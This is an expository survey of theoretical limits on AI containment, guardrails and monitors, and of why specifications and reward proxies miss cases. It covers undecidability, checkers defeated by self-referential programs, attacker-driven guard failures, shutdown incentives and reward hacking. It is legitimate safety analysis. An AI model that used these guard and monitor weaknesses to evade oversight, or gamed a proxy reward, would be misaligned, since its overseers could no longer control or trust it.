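Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these ideas to an imagined machine far more intelligent than any human. Their construction replaces the Goldbach search with an arbitrary program $T$ running on an arbitrary input $I$. The combined program, HaltHarm, first runs $T$ on $I$ and then harms people, so it harms people only if $T$ stops. A checker called Harm that could always recognise harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem:

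$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm},(T,I)) = \text{true} \iff T(I) \text{ stops}.$$

Since nothing can solve the halting problem, no such checker exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program that any computer can run, and that its inputs can be just as varied. They define containment as blocking the harmful programs and allowing all the others. Under these conditions, they conclude that total containment is impossible. A machine sealed in a box and unable to act on the world would harm nobody, but it would not meet this definition of containment because the box would also block everything harmless.

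The proof treats harm as a single named command in the program's language. If harm always came labelled like this, engineers could disable the command without having to predict anything. They could lock the safe and let the Goldbach program search forever. But real harm rarely comes with a label, and a 2026 result describes how much difference a label makes.

### Perfect guards and perfect monitors

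Amer and colleagues ask when a guard can be perfect, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Let $B$ be the set of outputs that a policy forbids, and suppose that the language model can produce every finite string of characters. Their first theorem is that

$$\text{a perfect guard exists} \iff B \text{ is decidable}.$$

An algorithm that decides $B$ can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose an engineer has a perfect guard and wants to know whether some string $w$ is forbidden. The guard's verdict may depend on the prompt, so she first needs a prompt that can lead to $w$. She tries every prompt with every possible setting of the model's random choices until one of them produces $w$. This search always ends, because the model can produce every string. She then runs the guard on that prompt and $w$ and learns from the verdict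 whether $w$ is forbidden, so this procedure decides $B$.

If $B$ is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect, which the theorem rules out. A sound guard for such a policy therefore blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. Using a language model as the guard doesn't help, and neither does randomness, since a randomized guard will be wrong at least half the time on some output.

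Whether a perfect guard exists therefore depends on the policy. A policy against phrases on a fixed list has one, because a program can check whether a text contains any of them. A policy against false sentences of arithmetic has none, and neither does a policy against programs that will ever perform a given harmful action, because no algorithm can decide which sentences or programs those are. A policy against messages that lead their reader to do harm also has no perfect guard if the reader carries out every program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No human reader does this, and Amer and colleagues warn that their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

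Their second theorem is that a perfect monitor exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden. A ban on named actions always meets this condition, because the monitor only has to compare the next action with a list. No guard can tell from reading alone, for every program, whether it will ever open the safe, but a monitor can let any program run and stop it the moment it tries. This works without settling Goldbach's conjecture, and the monitor never stops a program that would have left the safe alone. Ray's theorem about checks on an agent's tool calls makes a similar distinction.

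The advantage disappears when the violation is sending a forbidden text. Suppose an assistant must never send anyone a program that would open a safe. The monitor can detect the "send" command, but before allowing it, it has to decide whether the attached program would open a safe, which no guard can always do. A monitor on the recipient's computer can block the opening when it happens. The rule then concerns a named action again, but enforcing it requires a monitor where the harm occurs.

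The payments assistant's cap is a rule about a named action, while its privacy rule is about meaning. Nobody has defined "personal data" precisely enough to ask whether the privacy rule is decidable, so the theorem doesn't show that it is undecidable. Even a precise definition might not make a perfect guard possible, because the theorem shows that some precise rules have none.

Real language models also stop at some maximum length, so the theorem does not apply to them. With a length limit there are only finitely many possible outputs, and a big enough table could list the verdict for each. For an undecidable policy, though, no algorithm can construct the table for every length limit. Amer and colleagues note that this does not show that a guard for any particular model is impossible or even computationally demanding.

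### What a finite record can confirm

Pérez-Acle examines what evidence can establish about a program. A category of programs is "confirmable" if some procedure eventually outputs "yes" for every program in it and never for any other program. The procedure may run forever without an answer on programs outside the category.

| Requirement | Example | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
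|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program is given | No | No |
| Response | Eventually answer every customer | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first $T$ steps | Keep the safe shut for an hour | Yes | Yes, but it can take about $T$ steps |

The safety row follows from the halting problem. For confidentiality, we can compare two runs of the program, one with each memo. If one report begins with 7 and the other with 8, the program leaks. But if one run has published a number and the other has published nothing, the second may just be slow, so the difference doesn't yet prove a leak. For response, a late answer may still arrive, as with the payment confirmation, and answering today's customer doesn't guarantee that tomorrow's will get an answer.

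In line with the table, Pérez-Acle recommends that people drafting rules tie compliance to something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A finite record can then establish compliance, and no later event can undo it.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to write, for any sound checker of the "never open the safe" rule, a safe program that the checker can't approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound checker can't accept any such certificate, because the program would find it and open the safe. So the search never succeeds, and the program never opens the safe. For four simple checkers, the program was only about 940 characters longer than the checker.

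In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use a similar program. It runs an AI checker on the program's own text and loops forever if the checker answers that the program always stops. A checker that makes no false claims can't give that answer, so the program always stops. People who trust the checker can prove this in a few lines, but the checker itself has to abstain. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and able to solve everything that humans can provably solve. This result is narrower than it sounds, because the program is built around one particular checker, and a second checker that assumed the first was reliable could give the right answer.

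### What a time limit costs

A time limit makes all of these questions decidable, since the checker can run the program until the limit. However, a checker that is always right must take at least about $T/c$ steps on some program, where $T$ is the limit and $c$ is a constant that depends on the checker. The proof uses another program of the same kind, which runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the limit is an hour and the checker answers after ten minutes, the program has fifty minutes left to do the opposite, which makes the answer wrong.

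Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran it for only half the limit, were wrong every time about the program written to defeat them.

The same reasoning applies to real computers, although their finite memory makes questions about their behaviour decidable in principle. A program with $m$ bits of memory can pass through $2^m$ states, and an always-correct checker may need about that many steps. For 64 bits, at a billion steps a second, that is about 585 years. When a rule forbids an act, no always-correct pre-check can be much faster in the worst case than running the program in a sandbox that blocks the act.

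These worst cases seem rare among programs that nobody designed to be difficult. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of between 4 and 24 instructions and tested each by running it for a limited number of steps. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2 per cent, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. Across all program lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

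One kind of error persisted at every limit from 64 steps up, where between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the programs that kept the secret failed the confidentiality test. Pérez-Acle examined the failures at 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that each program published the same endless sequence in both its runs but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other at any cut-off.

The simulations are good evidence that undecidability rarely causes trouble by accident. They are much weaker evidence about the programs that an AI agent writes, which are longer and have a purpose, and they don't measure how often an attacker would write a program to defeat the checker. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that sampling the programs differently would give different rates.

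### Does some prompt escape every guardrail?

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, reaches the much broader conclusion that every policy has harmful prompts that will get past its guardrails. Vassilev is a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. In a statement that June, NIST said the result shows that, whatever rules an AI system has, some prompt will get around them.

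The proof adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Choose a number $n$ and consider this statement about a forbidden prompt $x$:

$$\text{every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits.}$$

There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, so the statement "no program of $n$ bits or fewer outputs this prompt" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. A program could search all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which a checker accepts a proof of the statement. If $n$ is one million, writing $n$ down takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length of, say, 50,000 bits. If the search succeeded, a program of about 50,000 bits would output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. So the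 search must fail, and for a large enough $n$ the checker can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

The proof shows that the checker can't establish some truths about the length of the shortest program that outputs a forbidden prompt. But a guardrail can block a prompt without determining that length. For example, the proof applies to a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "explosive", because infinitely many prompts contain it. The checker can't establish the length of the shortest program for most of these prompts, but it can block every one by finding the word.

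The proof has two further problems. Vassilev defines forbidden prompts as those that the policy prohibits and blocks, so by definition none of them gets through. The search also goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes that a program can already identify them. Showing that some harmful prompt escapes would require a different theorem. The theorem on perfect guards comes closer, but it requires an undecidable policy, and even then a guard could stop every harmful prompt by also blocking harmless ones.

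Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real models, which limit prompt length, and divides the proof into two cases. In the first, each forbidden prompt has a program of $n$ bits or fewer that outputs it. The statement that a prompt needs a longer program is then false for every forbidden prompt, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify it as satisfying the theorem. But failing to prove a false statement is not a weakness in a checker. In the second case, some forbidden prompt does need a longer program, and Vassilev repeats the earlier argument about program length.

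The second version also relies on making $n$ large, but a limit on prompt length restricts $n$, because a program can output any prompt by storing a copy of it and so never needs to be much longer than the prompt. Only finitely many prompts fit within the limit, so a perfect guard exists in principle, if only as an impossibly large table. The finite version adds the practical point that there are far too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all. This is a good reason to distrust a clean test record, but it doesn't depend on Gödel.

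*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) also reasons from the length of descriptions, and concludes that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour once the behaviours become complex enough. This conclusion too needs a qualification, because a program can still check some rules, such as a ban on a particular word, however complex the text is. The paper proposes that each behaviour come with its own proof, much as in proof-carrying code.

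### Updating the rules or controlling the action

Based on the theorem, NIST recommends continuous monitoring and updating instead of a "one and done" approach to security. It advises developers to keep trying to find harmful prompts before attackers do, and to update the guardrails to cover each one. It also advises them to limit the damage from a successful attack and recover quickly. Vassilev wants finding a new weakness to cost more than attackers can afford.

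This is sensible advice for guardrails that judge meaning, though the theorem doesn't establish it. Better support comes from a large public competition, cited by Vassilev, in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

For rules that must hold without exception, Amer and colleagues recommend focusing on stopping a harmful action when the agent attempts it, rather than on judging the wording of requests beforehand. Under NIST's approach, the payments assistant's developers would keep updating its guardrails to recognise new kinds of fraudulent request. With a monitor at the bank, the cap holds whichever request the assistant accepts, including requests that nobody has thought of yet.

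The two recommendations suit different harms. If a chatbot gives someone instructions for making a weapon, the harmful step happens later, where the developer can't monitor or stop it. The developer therefore has to judge the text and keep correcting the system that judges it. If an agent deletes files or moves money, a monitor can intercept the action itself. The monitor's operators will still need to update it when the agent gets new tools, but they won't need to anticipate every new way of phrasing a request.

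### Approving only what comes with a proof

The main reply to these theorems is that engineers don't have to run arbitrary programs, which defenders of guaranteed-safe AI also argue. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, makes this argument in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to verify, although no method can verify all programs. *On Controllability of AI*, which is generally pessimistic about control, also notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs.

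A gatekeeper can therefore approve the programs it can prove safe and reject everything else. It would turn away the Goldbach program, and unless someone needs to run that program, nothing is lost. Pérez-Acle puts the requirement exactly. If $O$ is the set of programs that the gatekeeper must admit and $P$ the set of all permitted programs, it needs a set $A$ that it can check, with

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

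Some systems already work this way. Linux lets users load small extension programs into the core of the operating system, but only if a built-in verifier can prove them safe. Ethereum limits the computation in every transaction, so none can run forever.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the argument. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a superintelligence facing problems like epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions. CSER replies that a machine doesn't need to run arbitrary programs to solve even very hard problems. They disagree about how much useful work verifiable programs can do, and neither side proves its point. Alfonseca and colleagues also write that, at best, people will have to accept a small but positive error rate. That follows only if the checker has to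 classify every program as safe or harmful, because a checker that may reject any program it can't prove safe never has to approve a harmful one.

Simple rules can reject many safe programs. In an exhaustive study of small artificial machines, Pérez-Acle admitted only those with no forbidden operation anywhere in their design. This rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. A more sophisticated verifier would admit more. Amer and colleagues point out that blocking an output can reduce safety as well as usefulness, because the output might contain a warning or a remedy.

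Even the best verifier can't certify every safe program, because some safe programs have no proof in the formal theory it relies on, as *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, agrees that people may be able to certify one fixed, finite system. But no algorithm can determine, for every certified system that rewrites itself, whether the next version will still be safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that certification can last only for systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving, which he considers narrow and no longer general.

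The argument from design also applies here. Engineers can refuse to install a future version until it comes with a proof that it is safe, rather than trying to predict whether it will be. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an operating system could remember which proofs it has checked, so that each version would need checking only once. Such a system could keep changing, but only in ways that someone or something can prove safe, so it might have to pass up improvements that lack a proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards this as a sacrifice that no engineering can remove. Its size is unknown, and the theorem gives no way to estimate it.

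### Why the theorems don't settle error rates

A guard can make mistakes on infinitely many outputs and still have a very low error rate. Amer and colleagues show this by constructing such a guard. For any probability distribution over a language model's outputs and any small positive $\delta$, some finite set of outputs has total probability greater than $1-\delta$. The guard can store a table of that set, pass the permitted outputs in it and block every other string. It never passes a forbidden output, and it blocks a permitted one with probability less than $\delta$, even if the policy is undecidable.

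The construction proves that such a guard exists, but it isn't a practical way to build one, because someone would have to fill in the table correctly. Still, it means no theorem of this kind can set a minimum average error rate. A guard for an undecidable policy might be wrong once in ten outputs or once in ten billion, and measurement is the only way to find out which.

A low average doesn't protect against an attacker, who looks for the exceptions. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a given use comes from an attacker, $\sigma$ the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and $\lambda$ the least that such an output costs. The expected loss per use is then at least

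$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda.$$

If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, half of the attackers succeed, and each success costs a million dollars, the expected loss is at least 50 dollars per use, no matter how rarely the guard errs in ordinary traffic. The same holds for a decidable policy with a badly made guard. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule about meaning or effect specify the tolerated error rate, the assumed kinds of use and attacker, and who will review the mistakes.

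## Whether a specification can cover every case

Even a perfect checker enforces only the rule it was given, and that rule can be wrong for a particular case. Suppose the payments assistant's user falls ill abroad, and the hospital wants a deposit of 2,000 dollars before treating her. The monitor correctly enforces its 500-dollar cap and blocks the transfer she needs to get treatment.

A rule can also miss a case entirely, but that is easier to fix. A programmer can end any list of conditions with "otherwise, refuse", which gives every remaining case a response. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, in *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, ask engineers whether they have specified a response to out-of-range values for every input, and to an expected input that never arrives. Engineers can answer such questions by checking the inputs one at a time. But they have no similar procedure for confirming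 that every response is the one people would want, and "otherwise, refuse" gives a bad response in the hospital case.

### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature of general words their "open texture" and gave two reasons why lawmakers can't get rid of it. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't fully decided what they want. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have considered whether quiet matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so somebody has to decide that when the case first comes up.

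A stricter definition doesn't avoid the choice. The council could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, which is precise enough for a machine to check. That would ban motorised wheelchairs and allow horse-drawn carts. The definition determines the result in every case, including those nobody thought about when writing it.

Lon Fuller, who replied to Hart the same year, argued that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He imagined veterans putting a working wartime truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. This case is harder for anyone writing a specification to handle than an unclear word. A checker might flag an unclear word for a person to review, but it would have nothing to flag here because "vehicle" clearly covers the truck.

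Hart still thought rules were useful, since most things that drive up to a park gate are ordinary cars, which a ban on vehicles clearly covers. His argument shows that hard cases will occur, but not how often. A lift controller may never encounter one, while an assistant that reads its user's email could encounter several a day.

### The qualification problem

Even when every word in a specification is clear, nobody can list all the conditions an action needs to work. The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. One of his examples is a puzzle about getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat that holds two. The puzzle's description leaves out that the boat must have oars and must not leak, and a longer description would still leave something out.

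McCarthy's solution was to let a program assume that nothing unusual is going on unless it has evidence to the contrary. A rule about starting a car $x$ might be

$$\text{Key}(x) \wedge \text{Fuel}(x) \wedge \neg\text{Abnormal}(x) \Rightarrow \text{Starts}(x).$$

The program labels as few things abnormal as the known facts allow. Given only that the car has a key and fuel, it concludes that the car will start. If it is then given the facts that the battery is flat and that a flat battery makes a car abnormal, it withdraws the conclusion.

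This is a sensible way to plan a journey, but it can't support a guarantee. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never overturns a theorem. Engineers who verify software therefore use ordinary logic and write down their assumptions, such as "the network delivers every message exactly once". The proof is then valid, but the qualification problem remains in the list of assumptions.

### Incomplete contracts

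Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades. A complete contingent contract would state what an agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such a contract with a reward function, which assigns a number to everything an AI system might do. Its example is a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. The contract looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

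Some gaps in contracts are oversights. Others exist because a term would cost too much to draft, or because no court could verify compliance. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to learn more later. They may plan to renegotiate, or to let a judge with better information fill in the missing term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to a developer's choice between designing a fuller reward now and waiting to learn more. They add that releasing a system before learning more carries risks.

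Specifying only the measurable part of a job can make the rest of it worse. A garage that pays mechanics for each repair encourages them to invent faults, because the garage can count repairs but can't easily check a diagnosis. Economists have shown that it may be better to weaken or drop the reward for the measurable task. By the same reasoning, a strong reward for speed could make a self-driving car drive less considerately.

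Yet incomplete contracts mostly work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine someone paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase is in her path, she walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would probably feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. A fixed rule to protect vases wouldn't solve the problem, because the boxes may contain equipment that a trauma patient urgently needs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution must let AI systems draw on laws and social norms from outside their reward functions.

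Today's language models partly meet this need because they have learned from human writing that people don't want their vases broken. But a model that fills gaps this way relies on judgement, which is sometimes wrong. An engineer can't prove that the robot will respect every implied term unless someone first writes the terms down.

### A machine that doesn't know its objective

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly outside a laboratory or a game. He proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, rather than pursue a fixed objective. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour.

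One result he cites is that such a machine has an incentive to let people switch it off, or at least no incentive to prevent it. The reasoning also covers asking for permission. Suppose the payments assistant receives an unfamiliar invoice. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that the invoice is genuine, in which case paying is worth 10 to the user, and a 20 per cent chance that it is a fraud, which would cost her 30. Paying without asking is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2$ on average, and not paying is worth 0. If the assistant asks and the user can recognise a fraud, the average rises to $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. In general, if $u$ is the unknown value of an action to the user,

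$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[u],0).$$

The left side is the value of letting a well-informed person decide, and the right side is the best the machine can do alone. The advantage disappears if the machine is certain of $u$, or if the user approves every invoice without reading it. It must also be weighed against the burden of interrupting her, which in this example could be as high as 6.

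This proposal deals with unforeseen cases better than a fixed rule does, because the assistant could ask about the hospital deposit. But designers still have to specify the machine's initial beliefs about what people want and how it should interpret their behaviour. If those beliefs rule out the truth, no evidence will correct them. Russell says that the favourable results depend on such assumptions. He also lists unsolved problems, including how a machine should act when people's interests conflict, and how to avoid giving it a reason to change their preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

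### When a proxy can never mislead

These arguments show why a written objective usually differs from the real one, without showing how much difference is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study a strict version of that question. A developer wants a system to maximise a true reward but gives it a substitute, called a proxy. They call the pair "hackable" if some change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average totals under the two rewards, this means that for some behaviours $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

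$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is really worth 1.

| Proxy reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | No | Leaving out one room can't outweigh either of the others |
| 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together |

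The same applies to a proxy that ignores differences in value. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. Small details are therefore safe to leave out only if they don't add up to something important.

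The first proxy in the table is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also act at random, it could clean the attic only if a coin lands heads. The proxy gives this policy 0.5 and always cleaning the kitchen 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1, so this proxy is hackable too.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If a system can choose any mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The reason is geometric. If the robot cleans the rooms with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, its average reward is

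$$J(p) = r_1p_1 + r_2p_2 + r_3p_3.$$

Each reward increases in a fixed direction through the space of possible probabilities. If two rewards increase in different directions, some small change in the probabilities raises one and lowers the other. Considering only behaviour that is nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't rule out such a change. If the set of behaviours is finite, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

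The theorem is sound, but the definition of hackability counts changes that may never matter. A proxy is hackable if some very good behaviour scores badly on it, even if the system is unlikely to learn that behaviour. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They also warn that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. In experiments they cite, optimising a hand-made proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

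*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition of reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy repaired by its method isn't hackable under this definition. The car may still drive much worse than it could, as long as it drives no worse than people do. This is easier for a developer to achieve than a perfect proxy, but it requires a base policy that is already acceptable.

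### Does information theory rule out a definition of harm?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a stronger claim, that nobody can ever completely specify harm. The argument uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain something is, and mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells us about another. Let $O$ be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and $K$ the information in a specification. Young's theorem is that if $O$ is external to the specification, then

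$$I(O;K) < H(O),$$

where $H(O)$ is the entropy of the true classification and $I(O;K)$ is the mutual information. In words, the specification never captures everything about harm.

The proof sketch has two steps. Because $O$ is external, it contains information that is missing from $K$. Perfect capture would require that nothing is missing, so capture can't be perfect. Everything depends on the word "external". Mutual information satisfies the identity

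$$I(O;K) = H(O) - H(O \mid K),$$

where the last term is the uncertainty about harm that remains once we know the specification. Young's inequality is therefore just the statement that this remaining uncertainty is above zero, which is what the first step assumes. If "external" only means that the standard comes from outside the system, the theorem is false. A bank's regulator can set a limit of 500 dollars, and a programmer can copy it into the code without losing any information.

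Young adds three conjectures based on the ambiguity of words like "harm". The argument for the first has a similar gap, because Young infers from positive entropy, $H(O) > 0$, that the specification must miss something. But a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a written record can capture its result completely.

Young's medical example is more persuasive than the theorem. Doctors choosing between one severely injured patient and five with moderate injuries may disagree about which choice does less harm, even if they agree on every medical fact. This is Hart's point about undecided aims. The example is a good reason to expect gaps in any definition of harm, but it doesn't prove that they are unavoidable or show how large they are.

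### Bugs in systems that came with proofs

Audits of finished software provide a different kind of evidence. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several servers. Each came with a machine-checked proof, and together they had about 108,000 lines of code. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications and by testing the servers while duplicating messages, interrupting disk writes and causing other faults.

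| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer connecting the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proof-searching program crashed, the tool reported that the software had passed |
| Specification | 2 | The specification didn't require a server to carry out each request only once |

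The missing requirement shows how a gap in a specification can go unnoticed. IronFleet's code discarded repeated requests, but when the researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they understood the property they had proved as not including that requirement. The researchers had understood the same technical term to include it.

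Only two of the 16 bugs were in the specification. Most of the others came from false assumptions about the surroundings, such as that a network never drops or duplicates messages. One server ran out of memory in code its developers had proved correct, which was possible because the proof didn't cover memory use. These are examples of the qualification problem more than of open texture.

The study also gives strong evidence for proof. In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the central protocols, the procedures that keep the servers in agreement. They also sampled 555 bugs reported over one year in four widely used systems without proofs, and found 12 in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unproved systems are larger and have many more users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally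 Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list message about the study, objects that a fair test would compare proof with other techniques at the same cost. The study does not make that comparison, so it is better evidence that the proved parts are reliable than that proofs are worth the money.

### Missing requirements in spacecraft

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied all the software errors on the Voyager and Galileo space probes that engineers classified as safety-related during integration and system testing, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program back to the human mistake behind it, and then to the flaw in the development process that made the mistake more likely.

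In about half the cases (52 per cent on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo), the software had the required function but performed it wrongly. The main human cause of such faults was a failure to recognise or understand what the software had to do. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind involved a requirement that nobody had identified. Faults in the connections between components usually came from poor communication between software developers and another team.

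Engineers found these errors before the software went into use, so the study is also evidence that testing can catch gaps in a specification. It doesn't count errors that testing missed, and it covers only two projects. But later work has similar findings. NASA (2013) describes a review in which most of 130 root causes came from inadequate understanding of a function or interface rather than coding mistakes. *AutoReq* (2017) cites an aerospace project where 49 per cent of the errors in requirements were wrong facts about the world. Lutz and Mikulski report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers on complex projects such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment.

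Lutz still favoured specifying first. Imprecise or unsystematic specifications were more than twice as likely to accompany safety-related faults in what the software did, and Lutz recommends adding formal specifications to those in ordinary language. Lutz also recommends requirements for "defensive design", such as checking inputs and stating what the software should do in unexpected conditions.

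### When proofs become cheap

Formal verification used to take a lot of work, largely because people had to write the proofs, which AI is now taking over. A checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still need to know that the AI has proved the right thing. Automating the proofs does not make it easier to decide what the software should do. *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems* quotes the software engineer Fred Brooks, who wrote in 1987 that the hardest part of building software is "deciding precisely what to build".

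Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that sorts invoices by due date, with a proof that it is correct. A natural formal requirement is that no invoice in the output is due later than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is easy. The requirement also has to state that the output contains exactly the same invoices as the input. Programmers know to check for this omission when they specify sorting, but there is no standard list of omissions to check for in a requirement like "treat customers fairly". The 2026 survey of language-model agents found that translated rules were well formed but often wrong in meaning, which suggests that AI can't yet reliably turn intentions into formal requirements.

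Having one AI model write both the code and the specification may also remove a safeguard. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can break its intended rule only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or the verifier contains a matching one. If a programmer and a specification writer each misread a requirement once in 100 times, and do so independently, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 times. If one AI model with the same error rate writes the code and the specification from a single reading of the requirement, both will be wrong about once in 100 times, and the proof will succeed despite the error.

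Faster automated proof makes specifications easier to test, because testing one can mean verifying a program many times. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes random changes to a program, such as disabling a statement, and checks whether the program still passes verification. If it does, the specification may be missing something. The tool rediscovered the gap in IronFleet, but it needed an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for a third, and each attempt meant verifying the program again.

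They also tested the specification by proving consequences of it. For a simple counter, they proved that the specification allowed a single operation to leave the counter at any value. A reader can see that this is wrong without understanding the formulas. Neither method will find a requirement that is missing from the code and that nobody has thought of. A proof also won't reveal a false claim about the world if the claim is consistent with the rest of the specification.

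The specification may also cover less than people assume. Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, has a formal specification, but Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes bugs in programs based on it. Antithesis, which sells software testing, calls a formal specification a great starting point but warns that such specifications are rarely complete.

### When a list of forbidden outcomes is enough

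Advocates of specifying first can reply that nobody needs a complete definition of harm. They only need to rule out certain outcomes, and a rule can do that by covering too much. Let $U$ be the set of outcomes that would be unacceptable and $F$ the set that the specification forbids. The specification is good enough to prevent them if

$$U \subseteq F.$$

A ban on all deletions covers the harmful ones without defining which deletions are harmful. IronFleet's specification had a gap, but its proof was still useful for the properties it covered.

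Like monitors, such broad bans work best on named actions. They are too restrictive for rules about meaning, since forbidding all email would protect personal data but make the assistant useless for email. Refusing must also be safe. An agent that does nothing leaves a database intact, but inaction would crash a car at speed and may kill a patient waiting for a deposit.

A partial specification also doesn't determine what the system will do within the limits it sets. If a developer rewards a robot for moving boxes and forbids it to touch the vase, the robot may still knock over a lamp. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues also applies to the actions that remain after a ban, so blocking the worst outcomes doesn't make an imperfect reward safe to optimise. Partial specification is therefore most convincing when the remaining mistakes are small enough to correct afterwards.

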